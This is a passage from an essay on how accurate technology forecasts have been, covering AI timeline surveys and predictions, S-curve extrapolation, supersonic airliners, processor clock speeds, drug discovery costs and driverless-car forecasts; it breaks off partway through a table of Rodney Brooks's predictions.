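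The mathematician I. J. Good left a better record, because he gave ranges and revised them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved about fifteen years later in eleven years, so he thought the goal was further away in 1970 than he had in 1959.

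### The poll of 1972

These quotations come from a few people who chose to speak. In a 1972 poll, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level. Michie published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* instead gives the impression that almost all the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. The discrepancy probably comes from different ways of counting the people who chose the twenty-year option.

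In either version, the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. Katja Grace, who founded the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, puts the median answer at fifty years in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so some people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up. The fifty-year date, 2022, passed without human-level AI, so the respondents who expected it by then were wrong. The 42% who expected it later could still be right.

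One reason for the contrast is selection. People with a striking view have more reason to publish it than people who think nothing much will happen, and editors have more reason to print it. AI Impacts, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, points out that people often state a belief because they think others do not hold it. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in AI did not indicate how quickly their authors expected progress towards human-level AI. There may have been many sceptics who did not publish their views.

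Selection also affects who becomes an expert, since someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away is less likely to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares AI researchers in general with those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's range of abilities. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by sixty or more among the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the preference for publishing early dates shifts the median forecast by less than a decade, and that the optimism of people who enter the field shifts it by around two decades. These are rough guesses, but the shifts are large compared with the spans being forecast.

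Selection cannot explain the whole difference between the poll and the quotations, because the poll came fifteen years after Simon's talk. By 1972 researchers had seen many of the early methods fail outside simplified problems. Nobody polled them in 1960, when they might have given much earlier dates.

Researchers became more careful after that. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. A count of AI's broken promises therefore has to separate forecasts of useful products from forecasts of human-level AI, most of which came before 1973.

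### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. It used a database compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

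The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, when it might still save them. They rejected it because, in the 55 cases where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

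Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts forecast AI no better than anyone else. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical to each other and to a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One of the columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction was labelled "expert authority", and exactly 62 entries had that label. It appears to have meant that the forecaster was either an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert relying on the opinion of experts. An expert who gave an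 argument or a model would therefore have been counted as a "non-expert".

Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. The journalist Darrach counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, a researcher in AI theory, did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups of forecasters:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
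|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

When the groups are sorted properly, specialists and outsiders differ, and the people closest to the work expect the earliest dates. They aren't necessarily more accurate, since the difference may come from their knowledge or from optimists being more likely to enter the field. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and adding or removing a few forecasts would change some of these percentages considerably.

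Two of the original findings still hold after the correction. Forecasters disagree by many decades, so most of them must be badly wrong whatever happens. Predictions also cluster 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the outsiders.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions were probably flawed because they resembled failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this comparison is misleading. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, the failed predictions include all three ten-year batches, two of the twenty-year batches and one of the thirty-year batches. The failures are therefore shorter on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. So if the failed old predictions look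 like the full set of recent ones, the old and new predictions must differ in some other way.

AI Impacts therefore compared the spans of old and new predictions. Predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar spans. All six predictions from before 1980 had spans shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Early public forecasters do seem to have been unusually optimistic, though six predictions is a small sample.

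People who keep naming a date twenty years off may be ignoring the evidence, or choosing a span long enough that nobody will hold them to it, but their forecasts can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks the necessary discovery has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year, and who learns nothing new, should put the median date about twenty years ahead in every forecast. The constant span is a sign of poor forecasting only if the forecaster should have learned something in the meantime.

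### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasts of AI scores on specific tests, by contrast, have sometimes been too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, began a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by June 2022. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best published score was then about 7%. The actual score was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the actual score was 67.5%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the contest's four tests, a measure of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering with the images.

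The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger, and its forecasts extended further into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute held it in 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on risks such as pandemics and AI. The median forecast for when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2035 among the superforecasters and 2030 among the AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the signed date errors were −10 years for the superforecasters and −5 years for the AI experts. Both forecasts fail the 30% rule.

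In 2025 the institute compared other forecasts with events. Across the mathematics olympiad and three benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to results at least as good as those AI systems achieved. The AI experts were closer, at 24.6%. A single surprise about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses, so they may not be independent. The result is still poor for the superforecasters, who are known for their accuracy in other fields.

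Researchers in AI have made errors in both directions on a single list. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* sets the dates that AI researchers had given for particular milestones in a 2016 survey against the years in which AI systems reached them:

| Milestone | Forecast | Reached | Signed date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 | −5 years |
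| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | −4 years |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2022 | −4 years |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | +1 year |
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2022 | +1 year |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by publication | Positive |
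| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021.5 | Not by publication | Positive |

Under the 30% rule, the two forecasts that were a year late succeed and the three in the top rows fail. The researchers knew the field but misjudged which parts would advance first. They were too pessimistic about answering questions and writing code, and too optimistic about a video game and handling cloth. This differs slightly from the earlier finding that forecasts about computing do well.

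### The moving date of human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times, asking each time when two larger events would happen. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, where the one in 2022 had covered two, and 2,778 researchers answered it. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* collects the years by which the researchers, taken together, gave each event a 50% chance:

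| Survey | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to the 2022 survey, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT's release between those two surveys is a plausible cause, although the 2023 survey was also larger and reached different people. Good's date in the 1960s, by contrast, kept moving later.

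The answers to the two questions are inconsistent, because the researchers put FAOL 69 to 104 years after HLMI. An occupation is a complicated task, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Most of the researchers probably pictured something different for each question, perhaps separate skills for HLMI and the disappearance of surgeons and lawyers for FAOL. An equally sensible wording of the question would have moved the headline date from 2047 into the next century.

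The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* uses a 2024 re-analysis of these surveys to argue that experts expect AI later than is usually reported. A commenter objected that at least a quarter of the experts gave a 100% chance of automation by 2103. If those answers are meant literally, many of the respondents are too confident for their dates to be strong evidence.

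On Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of volunteers, the date moved much further. In 2020 the typical forecast for the first general AI system was about fifty years away, and by the end of 2024 it was around 2031. To qualify, a system must, among other things, hold up in a long conversation against judges trying to expose it and assemble a model car from instructions. A system could meet all the conditions and still be unable to do many jobs, so some of the gap between the Metaculus forecasts and the researchers' comes from the definition.

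None of these dates has arrived. The shifts show how much the forecasters' opinions have changed, but we can't yet tell whether the new dates are more accurate than the old ones.

### Fast benchmarks and a distant date

Many forecasters who were surprised by the speed of progress on benchmarks name a very early date for human-level AI, but a forecaster can consistently be surprised and still refuse to name one.

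A benchmark tests one kind of task, but the surveys ask about every task, so their date depends on the hardest one. Suppose that human-level AI needs ten separate abilities, each with a 90% chance of existing by some year. If the chances are independent, the probability of having all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Even fast progress on nine of them would not bring the date much closer if the tenth were stuck. The abilities are probably not independent, since a better general method would help with several at once, which would make the combined chance higher.

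The tasks on which AI improves fastest are also unrepresentative of its progress in general. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI advances most quickly where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever worked. Code and competition mathematics can be checked this way, unlike running a café. He describes trials in which AI managers of a real café and a shop struggled to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

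Models' unreliability is another reason to expect a later date. Researchers often quote the length of task that a model completes half the time. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb that the model always succeeds at about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle third, but an employer would still need people for the tasks at which the model never succeeds.

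These arguments for a distant date are coherent, but similar ones have recently failed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, as "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Other critics held that agents would first need a major redesign, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Two months later Karpathy was describing new coding agents as a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had used more data and computing power without solving any of the supposed obstacles, and the models' errors had become rare enough for long tasks to succeed. Wiblin had been preparing an explanation of why experts' dates were getting later, and he published it just as opinion turned. He regards the gap between tidy, checkable work and messy work as one of the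 four largest open questions in forecasting AGI.

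## When a performance trend runs out

The critics who expected AI agents to stall in 2025 underestimated how long a trend would continue. Many forecasters of older technologies made the opposite mistake and extended a trend that soon flattened. Extrapolating from a series of measurements was the most accurate method in Mullins's study, but 52% of forecasts made this way still failed.

### The logistic curve

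The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as a differential equation:

*y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

Here *y* is the present level, *L* is the ceiling, *y*′ is the amount gained per year, and *k* is the growth rate when *y* is far below the ceiling. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate at any moment, *k*(1 − *y*/*L*). When *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The table shows the growth of a technology that starts at 35% a year, compounded continuously, or doubling about every two years.

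| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate | Slowdown so far | Years until halfway to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.7% | 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 31.5% | 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 26.3% | 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 3.5% | 90% | Passed 6 years ago |

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the technology is at 1% or 10% of its ceiling. Growth rates in the two cases differ by only about three percentage points a year, and real data are much noisier than that. For example, Farmer and Lafond found in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that the yearly change in the price of solar modules varies around its average by about 15 percentage points. With that much noise, telling the two growth rates apart would take roughly 90 years of data, even for someone who already knew *k*, but the technology would reach half its ceiling within 13 years.

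The ceiling also has a fairly small effect on the date. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the halfway point comes only about seven years later.

### Fitting the curve too early

A cautious forecaster might therefore fit an S-curve to the data instead of an exponential. Sandberg and colleagues show that this often fails because the ceiling has hardly begun to slow early growth, so early data contain plenty of information about *k* but very little about *L*. In one of their examples, growth doesn't slow until the technology is halfway to its ceiling. Until then, curves with different ceilings coincide, so even perfect measurements couldn't distinguish them.

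Fitted curves also tend to level off too early. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that used an S-curve to predict that COVID-19 would peak that October, with a total of 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Forecasts of when world oil production will peak have also tended to be too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that US production would peak around 1970, but he expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising.

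The error comes partly from the method. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured this bias by adding noise to simulated S-curves with a known ceiling and fitting new curves to the early part of the data. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Another common fitting method gave a median estimate of 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

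The logistic curve may also be the wrong shape. Wagenvoort compared 120 histories of technology adoption and found that an asymmetric curve fitted them better. On that curve, growth at a tenth of the ceiling has slowed by about 22%, compared with 10% on the logistic curve. This would make a ceiling somewhat easier to detect. But these histories measure adoption, which is limited by the number of possible users, and performance may have no such limit.

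### Supersonic airliners

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600. If speeds had tripled again in the next 22 years, airliners would have reached 1,800 miles per hour by 1980. Boeing designed its supersonic airliner, the 2707, for about that speed.

The industry thought supersonic airliners were the natural next step. In 1961 Douglas published a design for an airliner that would fly at three times the speed of sound and could be flying by 1970. The company forecast a market for hundreds, according to the aviation history site AirVectors. Two years later President Kennedy launched a US programme, and Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* reports that he acknowledged European competition as a reason. FlightGlobal reports that forecasts presented to an airline industry conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic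 airliners between 1972 and 1978. British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected its share to be "at least 250".

Manufacturers built 36 supersonic airliners, including prototypes: 20 Concordes and 16 Soviet Tupolev Tu-144s. That is about 3% of the number forecast in 1967. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Congress cancelled the American programme in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

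The trend ended for economic reasons, well below the speeds that were physically possible. The US Air Force's SR-71 was already flying at more than three times the speed of sound in the 1960s. But Concorde carried only about a hundred passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Concorde also made a sonic boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left mainly routes across oceans. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a chapter of a 1980 report to the US Congress, lists environmental limits, fuel costs, passenger numbers and route length among the factors that would decide whether such an aircraft could be profitable. None of these appears in a graph of aircraft speeds, and a forecaster who looked only for a physical limit would have set the ceiling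 far too high.

By 1980 the official view had changed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that airlines would buy 2,200 to 3,300 long-range aircraft by 2010, and that most would be subsonic at least until the end of the century. Its report, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, gave a cruising speed of up to 600 miles per hour for the next generation of long-range jets, which is no faster than the 707. Even then, one estimate put the possible market for a new supersonic airliner at 300 to 500 aircraft in service by 2010. No supersonic airliners were in service that year, because Concorde had retired in 2003 without a replacement.

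No airline has offered supersonic flights since. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025, and that June a presidential order told regulators to repeal the ban on flights over land. These steps may remove one of the obstacles, but not the cost of fuel.

### Processor clock speeds

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from 33 megahertz in a fast personal computer to 3.8 gigahertz. In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005), the programmer Herb Sutter noted that if the trend up to 2003 had continued, 10-gigahertz chips would have been available by early 2005. They are still not available, and Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reaches 6.2 gigahertz only in short bursts.

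The earlier growth had depended on a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If engineers halve a transistor's length, width, voltage and current, its power, which is voltage times current, falls to a quarter. Four of the smaller transistors fit where one did before, so the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre. The smaller transistors can also switch about twice as fast, so each generation of chips could run faster without getting hotter.

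This rule, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to their size, and raising the clock speed now made chips hotter.

Transistors continued to shrink. Intel's 3.8-gigahertz chip of 2004 had 125 million of them, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, on two joined pieces of silicon. The count doubled roughly every two years, the pace that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore had predicted, known as Moore's law. Over the same twenty years, peak clock speed rose by only about 60%.

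Trend forecasts of transistor counts have done well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that extrapolated technology trends and checked the results against data they had held back. In one of these studies, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the actual transistor counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. Before 2004, people often treated clock speed and transistor count as a single trend in computer power. A forecaster in 2004 would have been roughly right to extend the transistor trend but badly wrong to extend the clock speed trend.

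### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, the cost of new products soared, though their number didn't collapse. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold in total. They named the pattern Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

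They suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the existing ones, many of which are now cheap, so every success makes the next one harder. Regulators demanded more evidence after each scandal and rarely relaxed the rules. Companies added staff and projects in good years without much regard to returns, and they overestimated what screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target could achieve. Only the first cause resembles a technological ceiling, since the others stem from policy and management, which people can change.

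Trends of decline can also stop or reverse. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped around 2010 and then partly reversed. If Eroom's law had continued to hold, approvals per dollar would have halved again by about 2019. The US regulator approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Some of the improvement came from better knowledge of the genetics of disease, and some from a shift towards rare diseases, where trials can be smaller and regulators more lenient. A drug for a few thousand patients counts as one approval, the same as a drug for millions, so the rise in approvals may overstate the gain in health.

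### How well trends have held

These three cases are well known partly because the trends broke. To find out how often extrapolation works, researchers have tested it on many technologies by hindcasting. They make a forecast using only data from before some past year, then compare it with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws of progress using cost data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, performed best. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind. The two are hard to separate because production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, rising by a similar percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict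 technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The range widened from a factor of two on either side of the forecast to a factor of about five.

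Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this growth. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that is never undone. If a forecaster estimates the rate from *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. With five yearly changes of data, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. With sixteen yearly changes, the typical error at twenty years is about six and a half times as large as at one year.

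The formula matched the way errors grew in thousands of hindcasts for 53 technologies. The errors were larger than the simplest version of the model implied, so Farmer and Lafond had to allow for shocks in one year carrying over into the next. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some trends were flattening, but few series were long enough to test this.

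The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, which a forecaster working partway through wouldn't have had. They could therefore have dropped a technology that improved for a while and then got worse. About three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and most of their price series come from a book published in 1972, so those series end before the 1973 oil shock.

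Other tests have found forecasts to be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of expert judgement with statistical models for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Extrapolation has a respectable record for costs over a decade or so, but the evidence is weaker for longer periods and doesn't cover measures such as speed.

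### When a new method takes over

A trend can outlast the method that produced it. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, but the jet engine let aircraft go faster. When clock speeds levelled off, chip designers put several processors on one chip to share the work. Each method follows its own S-curve, and if a new curve starts to rise as the old one flattens, overall performance can keep growing at a close to exponential rate for decades.

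A technology that reaches its limit may not be followed by a successor. A smooth line drawn through a series of successful methods is weak evidence that one will appear, because it includes only technologies for which a successor was found. Whether another S-curve will follow, and how long the flat stretch before it will last, can't be predicted from the mathematics of the first. The successor also has to be affordable and fit the same use. Supersonic flight was the obvious successor to the subsonic jet, and it worked, but few passengers would pay for it. Parallel processors succeeded, but they don't help much with a program whose steps must run one after another.

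New tools don't guarantee a new period of rapid improvement either. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of more than half each year between 2001 and 2014, but drug approvals per research dollar did not rise sharply. A forecaster who relies on a new method should therefore be able to name it and show that it already works on a small scale and that its cost is falling.

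### The rising cost of each gain

As a technology nears its ceiling, each further gain takes more effort. On a logistic curve, if growth is proportional to effort, holding the growth rate steady requires effort to rise in proportion to 1/(1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is performance and *L* is the ceiling. The effort required is 1.1 times the original level at 10% of the ceiling, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. Performance can therefore look exponential on a graph while the effort needed to sustain it climbs steeply.

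In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in several fields. They divided the growth rate of an output, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop, by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, and research productivity in that field fell by about 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years.

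The measure is imperfect because some of the spending goes on improvements that the chosen output doesn't capture, such as chips that use less power, and because rival companies duplicate one another's work. The economists can show that progress became more expensive, but not how much of the increase came from a ceiling.

Rising research effort is also a poor guide to when a trend will end. Under the simple logistic rule, an eighteenfold increase in effort would put the number of transistors on a chip at 94% of its ceiling in 2014, with almost no growth left. The number has since multiplied many times. Research on chips had been getting less productive for four decades, but Moore's law continued because companies hired more researchers. With productivity falling 7% a year, they have to double their research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. The trend could therefore end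 when they can no longer afford to do so, even if the physical limit is still far away.

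## When a bottleneck holds a technology back

A technology can arrive later than forecast even when the trends behind it continue. If it needs several advances, the slowest one (the bottleneck) determines when it arrives, and faster progress on the others doesn't make it arrive sooner.

### The arithmetic of many steps

The chances multiply here as they did for the ten abilities that human-level AI might need. If a project has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is about 11%. For the project to have an even chance of finishing on time, each step would need about a 93% chance of being ready.

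The result is much worse if planners schedule each step for the date by which it has a 50% chance of being ready. Ten independent steps then have about one chance in a thousand of all being ready on time. This assumes that the steps run side by side, so finishing one early doesn't help the others. When steps follow one another, an early finish can make up for a late one, as long as the next team is ready to start.

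In practice, steps are rarely independent. They may share a budget, a supplier or a scientific method, and engineers can sometimes find a way around a stuck step. The table shows how much this matters when each step has an 80% chance of success without a backup.

| How the ten steps are related | Chance that all ten are on time |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11% |
| Shared conditions: each step has a 95% chance in good times and 65% in bad times, which are equally likely | 31% |
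| Independent, but each has a backup with a 50% chance of working | 35% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% |

Changing how the steps are linked can therefore raise the overall probability from 11% to 80%, even if each step's probability stays the same. A forecaster who multiplies probabilities has to justify the assumption about these links as carefully as the probabilities themselves.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

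The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the path to it into ten steps:

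| Step | Chance by 2043, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
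| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The five technical steps alone give about 1%. The other five together have a 38% chance, which reduces the total to 0.4%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid even if the steps are correlated, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs are. They gave higher odds to building chip factories and power plants than they would have without assuming earlier success, and lower odds to avoiding war and regulation.

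It is unclear whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted the numbers enough. To estimate the fifth step, a forecaster has to assume that AI already learns faster than people, costs less than $25 an hour and can operate cheap robots. Investors would then be desperate to build chip factories, so 46% looks low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that if AI needed something like a billion silicon wafers, the investment would be nearly impossible anyway.

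Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also deny having ignored other routes, because their steps don't specify a particular algorithm. This is mostly fair. The need for robots is hard to avoid when the definition includes nearly all human work, although a forecaster with a narrower definition could drop that step. Much of the pessimism comes from the broad definition, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expect "stunning advancements" before 2043.

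They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost inevitably gives a low answer. To reach 10%, the steps would have to average about 79%, and people rarely feel that sure about any large technical problem. Splitting the same path into twenty steps would probably lower the answer further, even though the technology's prospects would be the same. The calculation is more useful for comparing steps. If the running-cost step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%, a larger increase than making any other step certain would produce.

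Allyn-Feuer cites as evidence of good judgement his 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over, though it may be limited to certain areas and weather. He expected the many unusual situations on the road to cause the delay. He was right about the cause, but his date is debatable. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

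### The dates for driverless cars

In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a self-driving Google prototype with no steering wheel. The car's sensors, maps and control software worked well enough for that trip, and companies began to predict the years in which self-driving cars would handle other trips.

| Company | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
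| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of Level 4 cars for ride services in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within about two years of a 2020 start, enough for a million trips a day | About 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 trips a week in early 2026 |

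Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, keeps a longer list of 20 such forecasts that executives had made by 2017. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* reports that 18 had come due and that none of those had come true, either by the stated year or since. The forecasts missed their deadlines even under a looser definition of "driverless", but the claim that none has come true since depends on a strict one.

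In late 2026, Waymo is large for a new service but accounts for a tiny share of American driving. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) puts Waymo at more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. That is at least 71,000 rides a day, or about 7% of the million a day that Waymo had in mind in 2018. Its cars drive around 50 million driverless miles a quarter, and Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000.

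Waymo's forecasts are still ambitious. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Infobae's December figure is a minimum, so the true number may be much higher. But in California, Waymo's largest market, weekly rides in September were only about 8% above their April peak, so a national doubling during the year looks unlikely.

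In China, Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, according to company results reported in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Baidu counts 30 cities in its "footprint", but these include London and Hong Kong, where it was still testing.

### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most state that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about taxis, with one about electric cars:

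| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
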